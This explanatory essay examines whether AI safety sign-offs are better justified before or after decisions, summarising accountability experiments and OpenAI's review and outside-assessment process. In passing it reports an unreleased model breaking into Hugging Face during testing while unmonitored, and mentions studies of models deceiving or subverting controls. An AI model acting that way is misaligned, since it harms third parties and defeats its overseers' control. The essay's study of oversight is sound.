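# Justifying AI safety sign-offs before or after the decision

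## What accountability, timing and sign-off mean

A safety sign-off is a recorded statement, by a named person or group, that an AI system may go to its next stage, such as further training, use by the developer's own staff, or release to the public. AI companies rely on sign-offs because their most capable models could help an attacker break into computer networks or a novice make a biological weapon, and somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The person who makes that judgment usually must also explain it, either before or after the approval. Experiments suggest that the timing changes how people think, because those who expect to justify a judgment they have not yet made tend to look for its weak points, while those defending a judgment they have already made mostly look for reasons why they were right.

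Whether a sign-off should be justified before or after the decision is hard to ask precisely, because many people make judgments before a model is released, and an explanation given after one judgment comes before the next. "Accountability" also covers arrangements that have little in common.

### Who answers to whom

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain and justify one's judgments to someone who may approve or sanction them. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on how intelligence agencies should supervise their analysts, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules, and with what consequences for those who fall short.

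OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fills in the blanks like this. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards on a new model are adequate. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, dated April 2025, the group answers to the company's leadership. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and chooses whether to reappoint them, so the people who read the group's reasons control its membership. A committee that answered to a regulator would be accountable too, and would have quite different things to worry about. (OpenAI is now rewriting the policy. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported, the company decided that a document dating mostly from 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building.)

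In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A veto or bad publicity is enough of a consequence, and it only has to be possible. By that standard, a company that posts a safety document on its website has been open but not yet accountable, since no particular reader has to question it.

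Holding people to account can also make them more cautious without making them better judges. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling countries that are building nuclear weapons from countries that are not. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, another accepts many misses to avoid a single false alarm, and the third weighs the two errors equally. Pressure from above can shift an analyst's threshold for raising an alarm, but it doesn't improve the analyst's ability to tell the countries apart unless it changes what evidence the analyst looks at or how. Similarly, a reviewer who blocks more AI models after a scolding may only have shifted the threshold. Anyone who wants reviewers to justify themselves at a particular moment has to show that this makes them think better, not just that it makes them block more models.

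### Timing, standard and audience

People who call for reviewers to be "held accountable" often conflate three questions: whether the reviewer has already committed to a view, what she is accountable for, and whether she knows what her audience wants to hear.

Pre-decisional accountability means knowing, before forming or stating a judgment, that one will have to justify it. Post-decisional accountability means having to justify a judgment to which one is already committed. Suppose a reviewer must recommend whether to give a coding agent open internet access. If she hears at the outset that the board will question her, her accountability is pre-decisional. If she recommends access and the board demands her reasons a week later without warning, it is post-decisional.

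Bovens might object to the word "pre-decisional", because he calls accountability retrospective by nature. In his view, people account for what they have done, and consulting them beforehand is something else. But he also grants that officials anticipate the verdict and adjust their policies to it. The psychologists' term requires only that anticipation, so the reviewer can explain her decision afterwards, as long as she knows before making it that she will have to.

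Accountability also varies by the standard applied. Process accountability means answering for how one reached a judgment, whatever the result, while outcome accountability means answering for the result, however one reached it. Suppose an auditor checks whether a model could help a hacker. Under process accountability, she answers for whether she tested a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests and whether she disclosed what she had no time to test. Under outcome accountability, she answers for whether hackers later used the model.

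Tetlock and Mellers describe the dispute between process and outcome accountability. Defenders of process accountability consider it unfair to blame analysts for events outside their control, and note that people game results. When division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz could earn bonuses only if earnings rose over the previous year, they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to keep earnings rising. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that procedures become ritual and that staff put their effort into looking rigorous. Some banks combine the two standards by letting traders profit from being right, but only within set risk limits. A trader who makes "too much money" by breaking those limits can lose their job.

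Outcomes are an especially awkward standard for judging people who review AI models. When a reviewer blocks a model, nobody sees what it would have done, so there is little evidence if the decision was wrong. Tetlock and Mellers raise the same difficulty about forecasts of what a policy would achieve when the government never adopts it.

An audience is known if the person judging can tell in advance what the people she answers to want to hear. For example, a red-teamer who has heard the head of product promise a launch date knows what report would be welcome, but she wouldn't know if her report went to a stranger whose opinions she couldn't guess. In an interview with Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock described people who move towards their audience's views and snap back once the audience has gone. He calls these changes "elastic-band shifts".

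He also told Beck that he thinks accountability does some good when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Good timing is therefore not enough. A reviewer who learns well in advance that she will answer to a chief executive eager to launch has pre-decisional accountability, but she may still write what the chief executive would like to read.

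### Findings, opinions and decisions

A red-teamer deliberately attacks or misuses a system to find its failures before others do, and records which requests, in which wording, produced them. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which AI developers describe their practices, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o before launch. Over several months, they had access to snapshots of the model at different stages of training and safety work. A finding may therefore concern a version that no customer ever uses, and someone other than the red-teamer has to judge whether it still applies.

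An auditor is an assessor outside the development team, and usually outside the company, who checks the company's safety claims and gives an opinion on them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside organisations that would do such work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, with conclusions for both the company and the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which lets readers see what its opinion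 leaves out.

A deployment reviewer is a person or committee that recommends or decides whether a model is fit for release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or their designee decides. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. It sends its recommendation and rationale to the leadership. The chief executive or designee can accept any remaining risk and can also act without the group's participation.

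The group's recommendation to deploy and the chief executive's approval are both sign-offs, though only the approval releases the model. A red-teamer's list of findings is not a sign-off. The red-teamer and the auditor sign off only if the company also wants them to state that testing has gone far enough for the model to move on.

### The chain behind a release

Sign-offs can fall at several points between training and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, when the company keeps the model in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, when it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely; and external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, lists continued development, internal use and deployment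 as separate activities that the company may permit once it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

The *Preparedness Framework* sets out several steps for the last of these permissions. OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for further evaluation first, which can include expert red-teaming and tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could occur, what safeguards are in place against it and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation to the leadership, which makes a decision that the board of directors can reverse. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the board's Safety and Security Committee may delay a major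 release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

Suppose a red-teamer attacks the model for two weeks, concludes that it is hard to misuse, and then writes her report. The report comes after her own judgment but before the committee's recommendation and the leadership's decision. Writing it may amount to defending a view she already holds, though for the committee it is evidence on an open question. Calling the report "pre-release" doesn't settle whether it came before or after the decision, because that depends on which decision is meant and who makes it.

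Politics has the same pattern. Bovens mentions ministers who take a stance and then must justify it to a parliamentary committee before they leave for a council meeting in Brussels. If they don't convince the committee, they may have to change their stance.

Some of the more important judgments come long before anyone considers a release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, although some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often much earlier. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model. Constantin reports the chief scientist's explanation that the company had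 underestimated what the model could do. Even a careful justification for the eventual release would have come too late to affect the choice not to run that monitoring.

A long chain also makes it hard to say who decided anything. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and lists four ways that courts, parliaments and other forums get round it. They can hold the organisation liable as a whole, make the person at the top answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the rest, or ask each individual to answer for their own part. OpenAI's policy makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for the decision to release, but leaves open who answers for a mistaken finding further down. Only individual accountability gives everyone in the chain a judgment of their own to justify, whether before or after they make it.

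### When people announce, write and read the reasons

Even when it is clear which decision is meant, "explain it beforehand" can mean that any of three things happens before the decision: a person learns that she will have to justify herself, she writes down her reasons, or somebody reads them.

Accountability is pre-decisional if people learn before they decide that they will have to justify their decision, regardless of when they write the justification. With a standing policy, members of the Safety Advisory Group who know the policy also know before they open a file that the leadership will expect a rationale, but they may still write it after making up their minds. A reviewer may come to a view in a meeting and type up her reasons that evening. She knew all along that she would have to, but by the time she writes them she has a position to protect. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies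 for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), all accountable participants learned before taking a stand that they would have to justify their opinions, and only the timing of writing down their thoughts varied.

Readers see the reasons later still, and at different times. OpenAI's leadership receives the group's rationale before it decides. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major deployments, sometimes with parts removed. Someone who reads the reasons before the decision can send weak ones back, but later readers can only criticise them or press for a new decision. Even so, later readers can influence what is written if the writer expects them while writing.

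In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to recording why it finds a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. It also commits to considering every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. An update written six months after launch comes after the decision to release the model but before the next judgment on whether its risks are still acceptable.

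## The 1989 experiment on thinking before and after taking a position

Much of the case for making people think before they commit themselves rests on a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues. Its 325 participants gave their views on four disputed policies: quotas for minority groups in admissions and hiring, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on new American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. The psychologists tested how people's thinking changed when they expected to defend their opinions, and whether the change depended on whether they had already stated those opinions.

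The experimenters randomly assigned participants to eight groups. Two groups did not have to justify their opinions and were told that their responses were anonymous and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. The other six expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Of these six, two knew nothing about their partner's views, two expected a liberal who favoured the quotas and the freeze and opposed tuition fees and the death penalty, and two expected a conservative who took the opposite view on all four issues.

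For each type of audience, one group had five minutes per issue to write down its thoughts before rating the policies on scales from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good. The other group gave its ratings first and wrote afterwards. The partner was going to see the ratings, but the experimenters promised to keep the written thoughts confidential. The thoughts therefore record what people privately considered, whereas a safety reviewer writes her rationale for a reader.

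### Scoring how people think

Two coders scored the thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. The score reflects how many distinct considerations a person takes into account (differentiation) and how far the person connects them (integration). It depends on an argument's structure rather than its conclusion, so supporters and opponents of the death penalty can both score high or low.

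One participant wrote that capital punishment was barbaric, that civilised societies don't kill to avenge crimes, and that it was hard to see why anyone struggled to understand this. That answer scored 1. Another participant felt that some crimes called for the death penalty but worried that the courts might execute an innocent person. That answer scored 3 because the writer recognised two considerations but didn't connect them. A third participant explained why victims and criminals see the matter differently, allowed that leniency is sometimes justified, and supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where there was no doubt about guilt. That answer scored 5 because the writer used the conflicting considerations to reach a conclusion. Nobody scored 7, which requires an awareness of complicated trade-offs.

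The two coders' scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87. Only one coder was unaware of the hypotheses, and the researchers used that coder's score whenever the two disagreed.

The groups had these mean scores:

| Audience | Thoughts written first | Position stated first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

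Whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after stating a position mattered most when they didn't know their partner's views. Those who wrote first averaged 2.05 for complexity and those who stated a position first averaged 1.39, although both groups expected the same conversation. An audience with unknown views raised complexity by about half a point when people wrote first. Once people had stated a position, every audience lowered it, by 0.17 to 0.32 points. With no audience, the order made no significant difference. Tetlock and colleagues had expected commitment alone to simplify people's thinking, but it did so only when people also expected to defend themselves.

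The researchers also measured how one-sided the thoughts were. They divided the number of liberal or conservative thoughts, whichever was larger, by the total number of thoughts, so someone who listed four liberal thoughts and one conservative thought would score 0.8. People who listed their thoughts first, for an unknown audience, averaged 0.75, while the groups that stated a position first averaged between 0.86 and 0.92. Having an audience made less difference on this measure. After stating a position, people who answered to nobody averaged 0.86, and only those who answered to a liberal audience averaged significantly higher.

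### Conformity, self-criticism and bolstering

Tetlock's explanation, the social contingency model, assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. If they know what their audience thinks and haven't yet committed themselves, the easiest thing to do is agree. The ratings showed this conformity. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers meant more liberal opinions, people who wrote first and answered to nobody averaged 4.8, compared with about 5.5 for those who expected a liberal partner and about 4.4 for those who expected a conservative. People who expected either partner showed hardly more complex thinking than those with no audience.

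When people don't know the audience's views, they have no safe opinion to adopt. The model predicts that they will engage in preemptive self-criticism, looking for objections to a view before adopting it. Since objections could come from either side, people have to consider both.

Once people have taken a position, backing down may look like a lack of conviction. They then turn to defensive bolstering, which means producing reasons for their position and against its critics. The thoughts people wrote down fitted this account. The correlation between their ratings and the number of liberal thoughts they listed was 0.60 when they listed their thoughts before giving the ratings and 0.74 when they listed them afterwards.

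People have more to defend when a decision has already gone wrong. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the 1985 essay in which Tetlock set out the model, describes an experiment by Fox and Staw on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action because one chose it. Decision-makers did this most when their jobs were insecure and they faced a sceptical board. An executive whose released model has caused harm is in a position closer to theirs than to that of the participants in the 1989 experiment, who had only ticked boxes about public policy.

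Contrary to their model, Tetlock and colleagues found that people moved towards their partner's views only if they wrote before rating the policies. They had expected conformity to be a quick, almost automatic response that would appear whatever the order of the tasks. Among people who rated the policies first, the average was 4.71 with a liberal partner and 4.67 with a conservative one. They concluded that people had moved towards the partner's position by thinking about the issue, probably by trying to see it as the partner would.

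Adding time for reflection may therefore not be enough on its own to improve safety reviews. If a reviewer knows that the chief executive wants to launch, writing out her thoughts before taking a position may help her find good reasons for launching. In his 1985 essay, Tetlock recommended further research on the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", which avoids this problem. People from different parts of an organisation argue opposing cases while the leaders keep their own views to themselves.

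### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment didn't test post-decisional accountability, in which people learn only after giving an opinion that they will have to defend it. All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before taking a stand.

People who rated the policies first may also have considered some objections before doing so, but not written them down later because by then they had a conversation to prepare for. Tetlock and colleagues thought that self-persuasion and rehearsing what would sound good to the partner were probably both happening.

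The four issues had no right answers, so the experiment measured the complexity of people's thinking and not the quality of their decisions. Someone who scores 1 on the death penalty may have a better view than someone who scores 5. Wording can also affect the score. In his interview with Beck, Tetlock said that coders of presidential speeches count qualifiers such as "however", "although" and "but" as signs of complexity, and words such as "moreover" as signs of the opposite. A reviewer could therefore score higher by writing "however" more often, without discovering anything new about a model.

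Even the best group's average was low, at 2.05. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) used the same scale and gave a score of 2 for hints of differentiation, such as a qualifier or an admission of uncertainty. The average therefore suggests that people hedged their opinions more often than they weighed one consideration against another. The effect of an unknown audience was significant for three of the issues, but for tuition fees there was only a trend in the expected direction.

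A group with more evenly divided politics might also have scored differently. These participants listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and the conservative thoughts often qualified a liberal argument, which raised its complexity.

### Warning people before or after they see the evidence

Two other experiments by Tetlock varied when people learned they would have to justify themselves, and both had a better standard for judging the results.

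In a study of first impressions published in 1983, students acted as jurors and judged whether a man called Mr Grey had committed murder. Schillemans (2022), in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, reports that 72 students took part and had two minutes to think about the evidence before recalling it. Jurors who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, a bias known as the primacy effect. According to Tetlock and Boettger, accountability eliminated this bias and improved the jurors' memory of the evidence. Psych Safety reports that the benefit disappeared if jurors learned they were accountable only after seeing the evidence.

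In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict how the same people had answered another 16. The researchers could check these predictions against the real answers. One group believed that its predictions were anonymous. Another learned before seeing any answers that it would have to justify its predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing the first 16 answers. The group told beforehand formed more complex impressions of the test-takers and made more accurate predictions than either of the other groups. Its confidence also matched its accuracy better.

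This is stronger evidence than the 1989 experiment provides, because people got more answers right. It also suggests that a warning given before the decision may still come too late. In the personality study, people who were warned after seeing the evidence but before making their predictions did worse than those who knew from the start, perhaps because they had read the answers less carefully or had already formed an impression. A deployment reviewer should therefore learn, before she opens the test results, that she will have to justify her recommendation.

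However, accountability doesn't always make predictions more accurate. Ruscio (2000) asked 112 people to make clinical predictions and found that accountability was unrelated to their accuracy, though under some conditions it improved how well they judged their own confidence.

Schillemans tested whether the murder-trial result would hold for professionals. Participants in the Netherlands read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semi-public organisation, nine suggesting that its chief executive was guilty of mismanagement and nine suggesting the opposite. Accountability had no effect in the first two samples, 86 students and 77 regulators, apparently because some participants missed the instruction telling them they would be held accountable. For the third sample, 85 judges and other legal professionals, Schillemans replaced the instruction. These participants instead faced the prospect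 of explaining themselves face to face to peers and professors in the same workshop, which was harder to overlook.

This time, accountable participants remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes about it than the others. They were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other in writing, and many people just listed them as bullet points. This counts somewhat against the theory, since such weighing is close to what integrative complexity measures. The experiment supports telling professionals in advance that they will have to explain themselves, but it couldn't replicate the difference between early and late warnings because Schillemans compared advance warning only with no accountability.

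Almost half of the regulators recalled the evidence without a mistake, compared with 8% of the students. But the regulators were at least as prone as the students to favour whichever side's evidence they had read last.

In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to test the effect of advance accountability on people who receive advice from an algorithm. Their earlier work found that people tend to follow such advice when it matches their stereotypes. This design, too, compares people who expect to justify their decisions with people who don't, and has no group that learns of the requirement only after deciding.

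### More thought about the wrong things

When people think harder, they can also give more thought to irrelevant information. Tetlock and Boettger showed this by asking 160 students to predict the grade average of a student named Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated one person for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of the students had rated each of these details as useless for predicting grades.

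The irrelevant details nonetheless pulled predictions towards the university's average of 3.0, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The effect was stronger among accountable students, who expected to justify their predictions in an interview. Their typical prediction was 0.62 points from the average without the details and 0.11 points from it with them, compared with 0.58 and 0.32 for the other students. A second task, in which students estimated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, gave similar results.

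When the extra details were relevant to Robert's grades, such as that he found his courses extremely interesting, accountable students made more extreme predictions than the other students, so they weren't just being cautious. Their difficulty was that they tried to use every detail. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality and therefore of poor grades, and another saw his short relationships as a sign of emotional instability.

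These students learned about the interview at a good time, before they saw any evidence. With the irrelevant details present, their complexity averaged 2.10, slightly above the highest group average in the policy experiment. Complex thinking made predictions worse here, although it had improved them in Tetlock and Kim's study.

The students could reasonably assume that a researcher who mentioned tennis had a purpose, because people rarely bring up irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation. Tetlock and Boettger took this explanation seriously, although they had told participants that the information might not be useful. A safety reviewer is likely to make the same assumption about a file that a company has prepared for her. If one test shows that a model can help with an attack and the rest of the file is reassuring but irrelevant, reading the whole file carefully could weaken her response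 to that test.

Accountability can also widen disagreements between colleagues. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, ran a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. They gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, received research data, and then predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Compared with colleagues who weren't accountable, accountable staff in the research and account departments relied more on the data, and accountable creative staff relied on it less. Brown calls this "policy bolstering", meaning that people favour the way of judging that their own department respects. Something similar could happen in a release review if security engineers and product managers each expect to explain themselves to their own bosses.

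In Brown's experiment, accountability also made people more confident whether or not their predictions were accurate. Its one clear benefit was that accountable staff paid closer attention to the quality of the research. When the data had little bearing on the question, they gave more weight to their own judgment.

### Conditions for a benefit

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed mixed evidence on when accountability reduces biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that it is most likely to encourage effortful self-criticism when people learn, before forming any opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also want accurate judgments, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about how people reach their judgments than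 about particular outcomes.

Some of these conditions are easier for companies to meet than others. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group expect to give reasons to leaders who are presumably well informed, but they may also have a good idea of what those leaders hope to hear. The list of conditions draws on many separate experiments, so it doesn't show how much benefit remains when one condition is not met.

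Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) conducted the most extensive survey of the evidence, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which covers 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on people's decisions and behaviour, but cautioned that such findings don't always carry over to public administration.

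Aleksovska and colleagues' method shows the direction of the effects but not their size. According to their supplement, they scored an experiment 1 if accountability had a positive effect, −1 if it had a negative effect and 0 if it had none, then averaged the scores. Two positive findings and one null finding would give 0.67, whether the improvements were tiny or enormous. The supplement also records 26 tests of accountability's effect on decision quality, a small number for a collection of that size.

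Most of the people in these experiments were unlike safety reviewers. According to Schillemans, who drew on the same review, 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples, and the effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals. Companies should therefore expect smaller effects on their reviewers than Tetlock found in his students.

Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, add that almost all of the earlier experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The researchers who ran those experiments had also chosen tasks to which they already knew the answers, whereas people approving a new AI model must judge something whose effects nobody has yet seen.

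## The forecasting tournament: answering for reasoning or for results

A company that tells its reviewers they will have to justify their judgments must also choose whether they will answer for their reasoning, their results or both. Researchers who study judgment have mostly recommended holding people accountable for their reasoning, and by 2013 this advice had reached managers. Government Executive's *How to Escape From Your Bad Decisions* (2013) warned that employees who answer only for results may make poor decisions and tell themselves that the ends will justify the means. It recommended asking them, long before anyone knows the result, to explain how they are deciding.

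A ten-month forecasting tournament later cast doubt on this advice, because the people who answered for their results made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning.

### The case for judging the process

The older advice rests partly on a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw on escalation of commitment. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's 2021 dissertation on accountability, reports that participants who expected to answer for how they decided put less into a failing course of action than those who expected to answer for the result. One plausible reason is that someone who answers for results needs the project to recover, while someone who answers for her reasoning can defend a decision to stop.

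Moser, Wolff and Soucek, in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, point out that Simonson and Staw never measured the more vigilant thinking they believed process accountability produced. To look for it, Moser and colleagues asked students to play a manager mentoring a trainee. Over eight stages, the 76 students whose data they analysed received mostly bad reports about the trainee, and at each stage they could keep, dismiss or transfer him. One group learned that a committee had picked the trainee. The other two groups learned that they had picked him themselves, and one of these also expected to explain its decision process to a panel of experts.

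Students who had picked the trainee and answered to nobody kept him longest. They were also more likely than the accountable students to favour good news about him when choosing which reports to read. Accountability seemed to make students give up on him sooner, mainly in the later stages, but the statistical support was modest. When Moser and colleagues compared the unaccountable students who had picked the trainee with the other two groups combined, the difference fell just short of significance over the whole exercise and was significant only in the later stages.

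They explain the delay by noting that people who must give good reasons want more information, which the students could get only by keeping the trainee. Each time the students kept him, they had one more decision to justify. A company that leaves a doubtful AI model in service to collect more data could get stuck in the same way.

FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's own study and records it as failed. In that attempt, from 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues kept as close as they could to the original materials and procedure. When they didn't find the original effects, they ran a second experiment that put more emphasis on accountability. The trainee experiment can't show whether Simonson and Staw's result is right, because nobody in it answered for results.

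In the other often-cited study, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants to judge how likely other people were to hold particular attitudes. According to Sluga, participants who answered for their procedure gave more accurate probabilities than those who answered for the outcome. However, they were not clearly more accurate than participants who weren't held accountable at all. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, report that process accountability left overall accuracy unchanged in both of the 1996 experiments. In the first, it improved only calibration, which is good when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In the second, it improved only discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true than to things that don't. Participants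 who answered for their procedure also used irrelevant information more often, as Tetlock and Boettger's students did when they predicted Robert's grades.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without telling the batter how to hit. They also suggested that the pressure causes stress that worsens judgment. Sluga notes that nobody tested this idea until 2017, when Häusser and colleagues found similar levels of stress under both kinds of accountability.

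The laboratory comparisons may also have been unfair. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that participants who answered for their process usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators preferred. They therefore had the advantages of answering to an audience whose views they didn't know. Most organisations, by contrast, have rules about good procedure, and an employee can satisfy evaluators by following a rule even if it is a bad one.

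Participants who answered for their process also usually expected an interview about their thinking, whereas in several studies those who answered for outcomes were only offered a bonus. Patil and colleagues suspect that the interview signalled respect and that this produced some of the benefit. They add that one or two words can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand.

### Ten months of forecasts

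The tournament described in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* ran from August 2014 to June 2015, with funding from an American intelligence research agency. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. They answered with probabilities. They could also write down their reasons and change their forecasts until each question closed.

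Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for their process, for their outcomes, or for both equally, which they called hybrid accountability. Everyone first took 90 minutes of training in guidelines for good forecasting, such as checking how often similar events had happened before, updating forecasts as news came in and reviewing their mistakes. They also learned how the researchers would judge them before the scored forecasting began. The tournament therefore compares two standards of pre-decisional accountability and doesn't compare early with late accountability.

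Forecasters who answered for their process received a monthly score out of 100. Half of the score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as forecasting often, citing web pages and reading news stories. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were without seeing the writer's name or probability. Forecasters who answered for outcomes received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions was settled, about three times a month. Those under hybrid accountability received both kinds of score.

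The accuracy measure was the Brier score. For each possible answer, it takes the difference between the forecaster's probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. It then squares the differences and adds them up, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who gives "yes" a 75% chance and "no" a 25% chance would score:

- if the answer is yes, (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125
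- if the answer is no, (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. They also recorded how often other forecasters changed their minds after reading a group's written reasons.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
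| Process and outcome | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Nothing | 0.411 | – |

Forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate as a group than those who answered for their process, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap was smaller for individual forecasters. It was barely significant on the Brier score and not significant on a second measure, the unsquared distance between forecast and truth.

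The score for people who answered for neither reasoning nor results looks much worse, but it's weaker evidence because, as Chang and colleagues caution, they didn't assign people to this group at random. Its members also used a separate platform and received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably made little difference, since untrained forecasters who answered for outcomes scored 0.269, about as well as trained ones. The lack of feedback may have mattered more, because people who don't find out how their forecasts turned out can't learn from them.

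Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help more at first, since guidelines spare beginners some common mistakes, and outcome accountability to help more later, once people had learned what worked. Instead, individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from the start of the season, and those accountable for outcomes were more accurate on later questions. Their lead as a group also grew over the life of each question, so they seem to have made better use of new information. Individuals under hybrid accountability were about as accurate as those accountable for outcomes throughout the season.

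Part of this advantage may have come from feedback. Forecasters who answered for their process could see how each question turned out, but they received their Brier scores only after the season ended, while the others saw theirs all year. The experiment can't separate the effect of having to answer for accuracy from the effect of regularly seeing one's scores.

Chang and colleagues also admit that they tested only one version of each system, and that better guidelines might have helped the process group more. But they had reason to expect the guidelines they chose to help, because the same training had improved accuracy in earlier years.

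### Persuasive reasons and accurate forecasts

Process accountability did help when forecasters shared what they knew. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after reading reasons from people who answered for their process than from those who answered for outcomes (see table). When readers changed a forecast, they made it more accurate 85% of the time, and the size of the improvement didn't depend on which group had written the reasons. The process group therefore helped its readers more by persuading them more often. Chang and colleagues think that people who have to defend their reasoning try harder to spell out what they would otherwise leave unsaid.

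This is a good reason to ask red-teamers and auditors to write down how they reached their conclusions, since other people have to build on their work. But it's also a reason for people who read safety rationales to be cautious, because the group that wrote the most persuasive reasons made the least accurate forecasts of the three randomly assigned groups. A board that finds a rationale convincing has learned that the reviewer explains herself well, but it still needs other evidence that she is right.

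Hybrid accountability looks attractive on these figures because it lost little accuracy or persuasiveness. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who work under it may be the best placed to develop new guidelines, because they must get good results and explain how their methods produce them. They are less sure that the gain always justifies the strain of working under complicated incentives.

### Where good practice is known and where it isn't

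In every group in the tournament, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate. But those who answered for their process, and so had the strongest incentive to use the guidelines, did worse than the others.

Chang and colleagues suggest that people who are judged on whether they follow good practice have an excuse when a forecast goes wrong, and less reason to look for a better method. This does little harm where good practice is already known. When people still have to discover it, they need to notice that the usual method has stopped working, and bad results are often the first sign.

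Earlier experiments fit part of this explanation. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, gave people two kinds of judgment task. Sluga describes the set-up as using features such as colour, size and shape to predict how popular phones would be with elderly customers. In the simpler version, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, so people could work out each amount and add them up. In the harder version, the value of one feature depended on the others, as if red made small phones popular and large ones unpopular. Adding up separate amounts doesn't work in that version, and people do better by remembering similar phones.

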